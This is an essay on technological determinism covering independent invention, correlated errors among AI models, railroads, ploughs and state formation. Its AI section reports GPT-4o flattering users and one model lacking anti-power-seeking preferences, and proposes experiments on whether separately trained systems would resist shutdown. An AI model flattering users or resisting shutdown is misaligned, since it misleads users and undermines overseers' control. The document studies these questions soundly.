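
Bell and Gray, who both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, lived in the same country and could read the same science. Their coincidence shows that the telephone was likely to be invented, given what Americans knew in 1876, but not that every society would eventually have gained that knowledge. Finding that out requires comparing societies that developed without contact.

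Barnett and colleagues compare the Spanish with the Aztecs, whose civilisation had developed separately for more than 10,000 years before Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigated and terraced farmland, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, officials who collected taxes, and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare these similarities to those between octopus and human eyes, which evolved separately but have much the same design.

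The list of about ten similarities is hard to judge without a list of the differences. Suppose there were 40 technologies and institutions, and each large agricultural society had an independent 50% chance of developing each one. Two societies with no contact would share ten of them on average, and each would have another ten that the other lacked. A list of only the shared ones would look like evidence of a law of development. The actual differences were considerable. The Spanish had iron tools, ocean-going ships and animal-drawn carts. The Aztecs had none of these, although people in Mexico had put wheels on small clay figures long before.

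In a comparison like this, similarity counts as repeated evidence only to the extent that the cases have no shared ancestry and have not borrowed from one another. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many were independent. If ten neighbouring peoples had inherited a custom from the same ancestors, or copied it from one another, they supplied one piece of evidence, not ten. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

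Spain borrowed or inherited most of what it shared with the Aztecs. Its numerals, including zero, came from India through the Islamic world, and its coins and street grids came from the ancient Mediterranean. The Aztecs likewise built on earlier Mexican civilisations. The comparison is therefore between the connected societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa and those of the Americas. That leaves two main cases instead of dozens, though they are much more separate than Bell and Gray were. Barnett and colleagues also cite the appearance of writing in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mexico. Egypt had contact with Mesopotamia, so those two cases may not be fully separate, but the Mexican scripts almost certainly developed independently.

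In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas (2026) collects cases in which societies took unusual technological paths. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, became the centre of a powerful and hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders made charts out of sticks to help them navigate. Maas's main argument is about which societies people are willing to count as civilisations. If someone defines a civilisation as a society with writing, stone monuments and a standing army, the claim that all civilisations developed these things is true by definition. The surviving evidence also favours some societies over others. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers in what is now Pakistan that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and little trace remains.

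A determinist could reply that such cases are too remote from modern industry to matter. Maas notes that Heilbroner later argued something similar, claiming that technical change followed a clearer path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome because capitalism guided it. Maas answers that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies made industrialisation possible, so nobody can say which societies were on the way to it. Heilbroner also concedes a good deal, because if technology follows a predictable path only under capitalism, its direction depends on a social arrangement as well as on the nature of the machines.

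Maas's cases rule out the claim that every complex society needs writing, but they don't show that Cahokia could have built a railway without it. Clancy takes an intermediate position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* after considering how different technology would be if human history were rerun from the beginning. Existing ideas can be combined in a vast number of ways, people explore these combinations haphazardly, and an option that gets an early lead tends to keep it. This suggests that the technology would be very different. On the other hand, useful combinations may be rare, people can reach the same natural regularity by many routes, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. Clancy concludes that the major technological paradigms would probably appear eventually, but their timing, order and details could vary a great deal.

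This view fits the evidence on duplicated research and is more plausible than either extreme. It is partly a judgement, though, because nobody can rerun history. It also doesn't specify how long "in the end" might take, so it would be consistent with a delay of two centuries, which would matter enormously to the people living through it.

### How similar are AI models?

Researchers have measured the similarity of AI models more precisely than the similarity of civilisations. Much of this work compares the models' mistakes, because two good models will often agree simply by being right.

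*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models had given to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% for random choice. Later, smaller tests found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

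Shared errors have practical effects. In the test of Colombian law, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used AI to choose which applicants to interview. If 20 employers each chose a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20% got none.

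Random choice is a poor baseline for judging whether the models influenced each other or learned from the same material, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, on a question with three wrong options, three-quarters of the models that err choose the most tempting one and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two models that err separately will then agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 59% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found, so the agreement could come from the questions.

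*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a better baseline. It estimates how often two models' errors would coincide by using the wrong answers that the other models gave to the same question. This can reveal that two models are unusually alike. But if all the models learned from the same text, the baseline already includes the effect of that text, so the method can't measure it. Comparing the models with people who had taken the same test would help to separate that effect from the rest of the baseline.

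Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. This could be because intelligence itself pushes models toward the same behaviour, but it could also come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, and that a good model answers those questions correctly but is marked wrong. These questions would account for one-fifteenth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, but two-fifths of the errors of one that scores 95%. Two highly accurate models would therefore appear to share many errors on questions that both had answered correctly.

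*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models answered six of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. These shared errors could come from shared training material, a common misconception or flawed questions, and the sample is too small to tell which.

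Open-ended requests avoid the problem of the answer key because they have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 such requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored how alike two responses were using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while responses to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%. When asked to describe a phone case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases.

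Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this reference point was too low, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and have a similar form. They found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request scored about 70% to 72%. Pairs from the original study scored above 80% two to three times as often as these pairs, so a real effect remained, but much of the apparent similarity came from the method of measurement.

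They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' creative responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

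The similarity is also easy to reduce. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the responses became more varied by several measures. The share built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% among the responses that could be classified. A default of this kind depends on the wording of the request as well as on the model.

### Do models say they want the same things?

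A comparison from late 2025 is closer to the argument about alignment because it concerned preferences. A researcher asked 22 models from five companies to rate, on a five-point scale, how they would feel about becoming more, or less, like each of 173 descriptions, such as "honest" or "power-seeking". All 22 opposed becoming more deceptive, more harmful or more power-seeking. The researcher had also rated how desirable each trait was for a safe and controllable system, and calculated how closely each model's preferences followed those ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Anthropic's models scored from about 0.62 to 0.73. Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

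The researcher tested whether AI systems are drawn toward being aligned, and concluded that alignment is a target developers aim at, not something models reach by themselves. Grok does show that a capable model can lack the preferences the others share, so capability does not make those preferences unavoidable. But a tendency toward them could still exist, because a company can overcome a real tendency by training against it. Musk had complained in July 2025 that hours of rewriting Grok's instructions had not stopped it from veering between left-wing views and Nazi rhetoric, and he blamed the text it had learned from. If he was right, that text gave the model tendencies its developers did not want.

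The 22 models clearly share a way of talking about themselves, but a model's statements are weak evidence of what it will do, as with GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad about curing cancer. In its answers, GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative and sycophantic, but users widely criticised it for flattering them. The desirability ratings were also chosen by one person, who counted a wish for autonomy as a sign of misalignment.

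### Shared ancestry among models

Galton's question applies to all these comparisons. The companies that make leading models collect much of their text from the same websites, books and computer code. Most use the same basic neural network design, and they follow similar post-training steps. They hire researchers from one another and read the same papers. Some models have also learned from text written by another company's model, either because developers used it deliberately or because it was already on the internet.

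Shared errors are particularly useful for detecting this kind of ancestry, just as a teacher has more reason to suspect copying when two pupils make the same odd mistakes than when they give the same correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that, in the larger data set, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models built on the same design about 8 points more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer were far more alike, giving the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

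Models from rival countries are also similar. In Jiang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.81 to the American GPT-4o and 0.82 to a model from another Chinese company. The researchers suggested that the models may have been trained on shared data sources or on text generated by other models, but they could not check because the companies keep their training methods secret.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared ancestry reduces the value of additional cases. If *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with each other, their average is only as informative as the average of

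*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. With 22 models and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6 independent models. Adding a thousand more would never raise it above 1.7. If the correlation were only 0.1, the 22 models would be worth about seven. Nobody knows the right figure for a tendency such as resisting shutdown, and it may be very different from the figure for exam questions. But a finding that every leading model misbehaves in some test, or that every one behaves well, could contain much less evidence than the number of models suggests.

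The resemblance among existing AI models is a reasonable guide to the defaults of current training methods, because the next model will learn from similar text in a similar way. It is weak evidence for a claim about most ways of training a capable system, because researchers have tried only one family of methods. It gives even less support to a claim about most possible goals.

### What separate histories would show

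War has sometimes separated scientists who had previously shared their work. During the First World War, according to Clancy, each side received the other's journals more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy scientists fell by 85%. Researchers later compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics grew further apart in each year of the war. During the Cold War, which lasted longer, Soviet mathematicians developed some fields that Americans hardly touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis recalled that Soviet colleagues helped him with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

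These cases count against the idea that everyone follows the same path regardless of contact. But the evidence is limited, because both sides had inherited the same science and some ideas still crossed the border. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never circulated abroad and counting how many of their results Western mathematicians reached independently. This would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

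AI developers could separate their models much more cleanly. Two teams could train models on collections of text that share no documents and contain nothing written by another model. Using different languages would help, though translations and shared cultural history would still connect the collections. The teams would also need to choose their training methods and rewards without consulting each other. Training the same model twice from different random starting values would not be enough, since everything else about its history would be the same.

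If several such systems, given the same opportunities, all tried to avoid being switched off, that would be strong evidence that the tendency comes from something they share as capable, goal-directed systems. It would support instrumental convergence much better than the same behaviour in any number of similar commercial chatbots. If only the models trained on human writing did it, there would be more reason to think they had learned it from us. If it appeared only in systems trained with one kind of reward, it would be explained by a training method that developers can change.

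Mixed results would also be informative if the teams varied one thing at a time. For instance, they could train four systems, one for each combination of two separate text collections and two reinforcement learning methods. If both systems trained with one method resisted shutdown and the other two did not, the method would be the likely cause. However, four systems would be too few to rule out chance, and training even one model close to the leading ones is extremely expensive. Smaller models are cheap enough to train many times, but they may lack the capability that makes the tendency a concern.

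## Measuring what a technology changed

Economists have tried to estimate how much a technology changed, and not only whether it mattered, by calculating what would have happened without it, such as how the nineteenth century would have gone without railways. Any such calculation depends on what people would have done instead, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### America without railroads

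In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads, which historians had often called indispensable. He calculated how much more it would have cost to move farm goods by river, canal and wagon than it actually cost by rail, and called the difference the social saving. He also assumed that farmers would have abandoned land too far from water, and counted the lost value of that land.

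*Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists freight rates from Fogel's book. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer between them cost 50 cents a ton. Suppose a farm lies beside a railway, 500 miles from its market. Sending a ton by rail costs $3.15. Without the railway, the farmer might cart it 20 miles to a river for $4.62, pay 50 cents to load it onto a boat and ship it 500 miles for $2.45, a total of $7.57. The wagon accounts for all of the increase, so a farmer on the riverbank would lose nothing at these rates.

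Fogel's total was about 2.7% of GDP. He considered this an upper limit, because people facing higher freight costs would have changed what they produced, or where, whenever that was cheaper than shipping the same goods by a worse route. On this reasoning, no single technology could have caused much of the country's growth.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, approached the question through land values. Comparing counties that had a railway with counties that did not would have been misleading, because a new line also affects places it doesn't touch. They therefore calculated each county's "market access", which is higher when its producers can reach more people cheaply. A simple version for county *c* adds up the populations *L* of all other counties *d*, and gives less weight to those that are costly to trade with:

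MA(*c*) = Σ τ(*c*,*d*)^(−θ) × *L*(*d*)

Here τ is the cost of trade between the two counties and θ is how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how farmland values responded to changes in market access as the railway network grew, then calculated market access without railways. Workers and capital can move but land can't, so in their model the benefit of better transport ends up in the price of land. Losing the railways would have reduced land values by an amount equivalent to 3.2% of GDP a year.

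This is close to Fogel's figure, but both calculations assume that the rest of the economy was efficient. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped that assumption in *Growth Off the Rails* and got a much larger number. In the manufacturing censuses they used, from 1860, 1870 and 1880, firms' costs averaged about 80% of their revenue. They took the gap between costs and revenue as a sign that obstacles such as high markups and difficulty in borrowing had kept firms too small.

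Suppose a workshop spends $80 on materials, labour and capital to make goods worth $100. A railway brings new customers, the workshop doubles in size, and it now turns $160 of inputs into goods worth $200. Its surplus has risen from $20 to $40, although it makes goods the same way as before. Fogel's method would count only the saving on freight. If the workshop had needed $100 of inputs to make $100 of goods, doubling in size would not have increased its surplus.

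Hornbeck and Rotemberg call this surplus aggregate productivity, which differs from efficiency. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (2020), a brief on an earlier version of their work, illustrates the difference with two workers. Amy is more efficient, but Sally nets her employer six times as much in an afternoon. Between 1860 and 1880, counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than others' had a 20% larger increase in surplus, almost entirely because they produced more. Hornbeck and Rotemberg then used a model of the whole economy to estimate how much the country would have lost without railways.

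| Estimate | Loss counted | What can adjust | Size in 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra freight costs and abandoned farmland | Routes, but little else | 2.7% of GDP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Fall in the value of farmland | People can move or leave the country | 3.2% of GDP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Surplus of output over input costs | People can move within the country | 5.5% of GDP |
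| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Surplus of output over input costs | People can move or leave the country | 26.7% of GDP |

These answers differ mainly because Hornbeck and Rotemberg count an additional loss. Their model also gives a loss in land value of 3.5% of GDP, which is close to the earlier figure. The additional loss would be zero if inputs everywhere had been worth exactly what they cost.

The highest figure, 26.7%, also assumes that people would have stayed away, or left, until the remaining workers were as well off as they really were in 1890. The typical American worker therefore loses nothing by assumption, but the population is 66% smaller, roughly its size in the late 1840s. If the population stays the same, the surplus falls by only 5.5% but workers' welfare falls by about a third. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between these extremes. They estimate a loss of 14% if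 the population were about a third smaller, as it would have been without the immigrants living in the country in 1890 and their white American-born children.

The weakest step in their calculation is how they treat the gap between revenue and cost. If the census missed some costs, part of the gap is an error and their estimate of the railways' effect is too large. They also assume that farming had the same kind of gap as manufacturing. Without that assumption, the estimated loss falls from 26.7% to 16.5%, which is still several times Fogel's figure.

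Fogel had argued that Americans could have dug more canals instead. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the canals he proposed would have offset only 12% of the loss from having no railways, which supports the older view that railways were hard to replace. But their result doesn't support hard determinism. In their model, the railways had such a large effect because credit and competition worked badly and because millions of immigrants could enter the country. The same railways would have had a smaller effect if credit had worked better or immigration had been more restricted.

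### Ploughs and women's work

White's argument about the stirrup depended on one kingdom. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested a similar claim about the plough in most of the world's countries. The economist Ester Boserup had proposed in 1970 that the plough gave men an advantage in farming, because controlling it and the animals that pull it takes upper-body strength. Ploughing is also harder to combine with childcare than hoeing is. Men therefore worked in the fields and women at home, and people came to see this arrangement as natural. Boserup thought such beliefs could outlast farming.

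Alesina and colleagues used a database of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups that records whether each had the plough. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population has plough-using ancestors. They then compared 165 countries, allowing for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. In a country where everyone had such ancestors, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was 12.4 percentage points lower than in a country where nobody did. The actual share ranged from 16% in Pakistan to over 90% in Burundi.

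The causation could run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home might have been readier to adopt a tool that suited men. To address this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops people's ancestral lands could support. A plough is very useful for wheat, barley and rye, which farmers have to sow over large areas in a short time, but much less useful for sorghum and millet. Beliefs about women can't change the soil or rainfall, so they don't cause the differences in plough use that come from the land. Using only these differences, the researchers estimated a larger effect, about 21.6 points.

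This method works only if the type of crop affected women's work through the plough and in no other way. Alesina and colleagues say that this "cannot be taken for granted", and their own results cast doubt on it. Land suited to sorghum and millet had no clear connection with whether people adopted the plough, yet it predicted a labour-force share about 19 points higher, which the plough can hardly explain. The two crop measures also fail a standard test of whether they lead to consistent answers for women's employment, although they pass it for women's ownership of firms and seats in parliament. The figure of 21.6 points is therefore doubtful.

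Another comparison, which does not depend on the crops, found that among women in the same district, those from plough-using ethnic groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. It covered eight countries and found no clear effect in two, Mongolia and the Philippines. This smaller figure excludes any effect the plough had through national laws, but also many unrelated differences between countries. Comparing women within districts also helps with Galton's problem. The 165 countries are far from independent, because nearly all of Europe had the plough and most of sub-Saharan Africa did not.

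Alesina and colleagues also studied daughters of immigrants in the United States, who had all grown up with American laws and labour markets. Those whose parents came from countries with a history of plough use were less likely to work. This is good evidence that families pass on part of the effect as a belief. But even 12 points leaves most of the variation between countries to other causes, and the plough can't explain differences within western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used it. In an article for their publisher's blog, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn warned against concluding "that only history matters".

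### Weapons, rivals and the growth of states

Dafoe's theory that military competition pushes societies along a common path is harder to test because it concerns many societies over thousands of years. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues attempted a test in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used records from Seshat, a historical database, on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE to study what made states larger, more hierarchical and better organised.

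The researchers tested 17 possible causes, including trade, irrigation, inequality, religion, farming and war. They tried to predict a society's complexity a century later from its present complexity and more than 100,000 combinations of these causes. The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. Productive farming and a long history of farming also helped, while public works, markets and religion added little. In the fitted equation, the arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to a society's score for size one century later. One point on that scale is a tenfold difference, so the society would be about twice as large as otherwise expected.

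Farming seemed to be necessary for large states but did not guarantee them. In 23% of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE, no state of at least 100,000 square kilometres appeared before 1500 CE.

A technology can predict a later change without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Cavalry, for example, spread from the steppes north of the Black Sea along routes that also carried goods, ideas and people. If contact along those routes helped states to grow, cavalry would predict their growth even if it contributed little. Turchin and colleagues reply that large states can't have caused mounted warfare, because it began among people without states. This rules out one alternative explanation but not the influence of contact. Their predictions were very accurate partly because a society usually resembles what it was a century earlier.

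A more basic problem for a determinist is that the study uses military technology as a measure of the intensity of warfare, on the grounds that people buy armour when their neighbours threaten them. The result could therefore mean that weapons made states grow, or that fear of attack made them grow and weapons were a sign of that fear. The study offers Hawaii as a case where the weapons themselves mattered. Before Captain Cook's arrival in 1778, at least four chiefdoms ruled the islands, and soon after Western arms became available, one ruler used them to unite the whole archipelago. Hawaii is a clear example, but it is a single, hand-picked case.

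The earlier *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) examined where the weapons came from, using records of which of 46 military technologies each of the same 373 societies had. World population, closeness to the main routes across Eurasia, iron and horse riding all predicted more advanced weapons. A state's own population, territory and quality of government did not matter much. This supports the determinist view that a single state has little control over the technology it faces. But the study measured closeness as distance from the Silk Routes, which automatically puts all of the Americas on the edge of the network, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between Eurasia and everywhere else.

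Further studies of this kind provide less confirmation than their number suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, covers eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used the Seshat database. A mistaken judgement in Seshat could affect all six.

The political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad studied competition more directly in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), using two centuries of data on how quickly countries took up new technologies. They expected fear of attack or coercion to lead governments to promote adoption, and expected this fear to be greater when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. Countries did adopt technology faster when power was less concentrated. In this account, competition affects adoption through government decisions,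 which fits both Dafoe's theory and the view that politics directs technology.

The main weakness is that the concentration of power has only one value for the whole world at any time. If 150 countries adopt technology quickly in a given decade, that gives 150 measurements of adoption but only one of world politics. Power has shifted substantially only a few times in 200 years, and other things changed at the same times, including trade, transport costs and the kinds of technology available. The direction of the effect is plausible, but using its size to predict how governments will respond to rivals in AI would be risky.

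### Moore's law

The studies of railroads, ploughs and states compare places or periods where the technology or its setting differed. This lets people who disagree about determinism agree on the size of an effect under particular conditions. Moore's law allows no such comparison, because it describes a single trend in one worldwide industry.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years would give about 77 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, had 57 billion.

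The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi argued in 2005 that the steadiness of Moore's law was technological determinism at work. The trend had continued for decades, little affected by the political and economic upheavals around it, and people had adapted their lives to each new generation of chips. MacKenzie had argued in the 1990s that the law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed their rivals would keep to the schedule and so set their own research targets by it. From the 1990s the industry also published detailed plans of what improvements chipmakers and their suppliers would need, and by when.

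Both explanations predict a smooth line. A bus that always arrives on time may be going as fast as the road allows, or its driver may be adjusting the speed to keep to a timetable, and the arrival times alone can't show which. It would help to know how much effort went into maintaining the trend. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Companies therefore kept the trend going with ever more effort. Ceruzzi could reply that competition left them no choice.

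Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat kept ordinary chips far below that, despite the company's plans and money. This shows that companies can't make every forecast come true, but physics may still not have set the pace of progress when forecasts did come true. To tell whether physics or expectations set that pace, historians would need to compare chipmakers that had similar knowledge and resources but expected different rates of progress. Few such comparisons are possible because nearly the whole industry followed the same forecast. Predictions about AI raise a similar difficulty when AI models learn from them.

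## How the older dispute ended

Most of these estimates date from after 2010. By then, the historians and sociologists who had argued longest about technological determinism no longer treated it as an open question. According to Shaw Garlock in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Winner had observed in 2001 that talk of inevitability was out of academic style. In 2006, *Technology and the Production of Difference* reported that few historians of technology were determinists and that versions of social construction dominated the field's theory. The economist Clive Lawson wrote that one of the few things recent writers about technology agreed on was that determinism must be wrong, though he thought this agreement hid a problem in how they treated technology.

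Such agreement could mean that the evidence had settled the matter or that people had grown tired of it. Both explanations have some support.

### Dafoe's count

Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism*, tried to measure opinion by searching Google Scholar for "technological determinism" and reviewing the 20 highest-ranked results from each of three leading journals: *Technology and Culture*, *Social Studies of Science*, and *Science, Technology & Human Values*. Only 25 of the 60 results contained an explicit verdict on determinism, and 19 of those (76%) were critical.

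The 25 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share of critics could plausibly have been anywhere from about 57% to 89%. The search probably favoured critics, because few people apply the phrase to themselves. The historian Ronald Kline judged that it had become a term of abuse, and the sociologist Michael Lynch called determinism a straw position, one that people attack but hardly anyone holds. An economist who concludes that railways were worth a quarter of American output doesn't need the phrase, and would probably publish in an economics journal, where Dafoe did not look.

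The count is therefore good evidence that scholars in this field mostly used the phrase to criticise other people. It can't show how many of them thought technology strongly constrains societies and, as a single total, it can't show when or why opinion changed.

### Why opinion moved

Scholars still disagreed about technological determinism in 1988. Misa reviewed ten years of writing by historians, philosophers and sociologists, and found that philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic determinists. Some business historians held that technology had determined the structure of the modern company, while labour historians described workers who weakened or defeated managers' plans for new machines. Historians of cities, physical science and technology took positions in between.

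Critics of determinism said that case studies had decided the question. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, a 1997 article by the philosopher Philip Brey, lists Noble's history of machine tools and Pinch and Bijker's work among the studies critics cited to show that determinist accounts did not fit the facts. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) give an example in *Introductory essay*, the opening chapter of a leading collection on social shaping. The German chemical company I.G. Farben and its predecessors learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure, then wood alcohol, and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps but not the third, although each step looks like the natural successor to the one before. The German state wanted fuel that did not depend on foreign supplies in wartime, and Du Pont had no such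 customer.

This is good evidence against the idea that each invention leads to the next by a logic of its own. But Germany's need for fuel came from military rivalry, so the case also fits Dafoe's theory that competition directs technology.

Other reasons for rejecting determinism had less to do with evidence. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that it encourages people to adapt to technical change instead of shaping it, and so removes an important part of life from politics. That is a reason to hope determinism is false. According to a 2014 article from the American Historical Association, technology must have human causes because it would otherwise have no history. This is true but proves little, since anyone who studies how a machine came about will find people making decisions, even if the outcome was inevitable.

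### Small-scale choices and large-scale patterns

Misa's main finding was that the scale of a study predicted its conclusion. Writers who gave technology a causal role in history took a broad view, while those who denied it that role studied events in detail. His further claim, that a small-scale study cannot give technology such a role, is too strong. Pelto's research on the Skolt Sámi covered one group of herders over a few years, and it treated the snowmobile as a major cause of what happened to them.

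The finding is convincing as a description of a tendency, though, and it has two possible explanations. Scale may affect what scholars see, because a historian who reads a company's memos finds people disagreeing, while one who compares centuries can't include that much detail. Or scholars may choose a scale that suits what they already believe. In the first case both sides could be reporting accurately, while in the second they would be selecting their evidence. A review of published work can't distinguish between these explanations. Two decades later, in *Findings follow framings*, Misa still considered the contradictory results of research at different scales the chief methodological problem. He suggested studying the same change at several scales.

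Dafoe argued that small-scale findings do not refute large-scale patterns. Traffic shows how this can be true. Of two roads into a city, the highway takes 10 minutes when empty and the coast road takes 20, and each takes one minute longer for every 100 cars on it. If 3,000 people drive in every morning and most of them want the quicker trip, about 2,000 will use the highway and 1,000 the coast road, because both trips then take 30 minutes. If 500 of the drivers always take the coast road for the view, the totals stay the same, because other drivers take their place on the highway. A researcher who interviewed only those 500 would correctly report that they chose freely, but would be wrong to think that their taste affected how the traffic divided.

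The same example shows the argument's limit. If 1,500 drivers insisted on taking the coast road for the view, the traffic would split evenly, and the coast road would take 35 minutes while the highway took 25. Small-scale findings count against a large-scale claim once the choices they describe are common enough to overwhelm whatever maintains the pattern. So Dafoe's argument defends determinism against a handful of case histories, but not against evidence that most societies could have chosen differently and kept to their choice.

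Constructivists reply that a pattern without a mechanism explains little. Someone who had only the traffic counts might think the highway naturally attracts two-thirds of drivers. But if the city introduced a toll that drivers disliked as much as an extra 10 minutes, traffic would divide evenly, and only someone who knew why drivers chose each road could have predicted that.

Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, makes a similar complaint about large-scale theories of modern society. They are often speculative and untested, and they make claims about "technology" that are supposed to hold equally for nuclear power and dentistry. But Brey thinks small-scale studies also explain too little by themselves. To understand why certain men liked the high-wheeled bicycle, a historian probably has to know what people in late nineteenth-century England considered manly, which a study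 of cyclists and manufacturers may not cover. Brey calls connecting the two scales one of the great unsolved problems in social science.

According to Brey, part of the difficulty is that "large-scale" can mean either big or general. Turchin and colleagues' research covers a great deal of history, but its main result concerns iron and cavalry. It is not a result about technology in general, which would need evidence from many kinds of technology.

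People can ask for a mechanism without accepting that history is determined. *Explaining large historical change* (2020) points out that events can depend heavily on accident and still involve causal processes that scholars can study. Dafoe's theory of competition is an attempt to describe one such process. If it is correct, it supplies the mechanism that constructivists said was missing.

### What scholars settled and what they dropped

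The argument did settle two things. Hard determinism is false, because the same device has had very different effects in different societies, as the stirrup did among the Franks and the Anglo-Saxons. Designs also often had workable alternatives, at least for a time, which people abandoned for reasons that included money, law and influence as well as engineering.

Neither conclusion shows that technology has only weak effects. MacKenzie and Wajcman say that the failure of hard determinism does not rule out a soft version, and that determinism is partly right as a theory of society. In a guide published by Aberystwyth University, the media scholar Daniel Chandler calls it a great mistake to infer from a technology's complicated relationship with society that the technology has no consequences. He cites the critic Raymond Williams, who thought it "a kind of madness" to be simply determined not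 to be deterministic.

The field mostly stopped asking how strong the remaining constraints are, and when. Such questions include how long a country can refuse a technology that its rivals use, and which features of a design stay open and for how many years. Economists and quantitative historians have worked on related problems. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, says that military historians generally sidestepped the debate, although soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. The absence of military historians left a large gap, because they might have known most about some of these questions and because war is where a society suffers most for falling behind.

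The question went unanswered partly because of the difference in scale and partly because the two sides meant different things by determinism. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that market competition forces companies to change their technology and that the threat of war does the same to states. They even write that competition makes technical change inevitable. But they count such pressure as social shaping, because markets and states are social institutions, while Dafoe counts it in favour of a kind of determinism.

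The Soviet Union's experience gives a reason for this choice of words. The state rewarded factory managers mainly for meeting short-term production targets, so a major innovation was risky and offered little prospect of reward. Reforms in 1965 tied rewards more closely to profit, but officials still set prices, and managers could earn most by continuing to make old products whose costs had fallen. Innovation slowed down. The pressure to innovate therefore depends on how a society organises its economy. This finding is useful, but the two labels imply different things about whether anyone can escape the pressure, and a single company that has to automate or go bankrupt can't escape it, even though markets are social.

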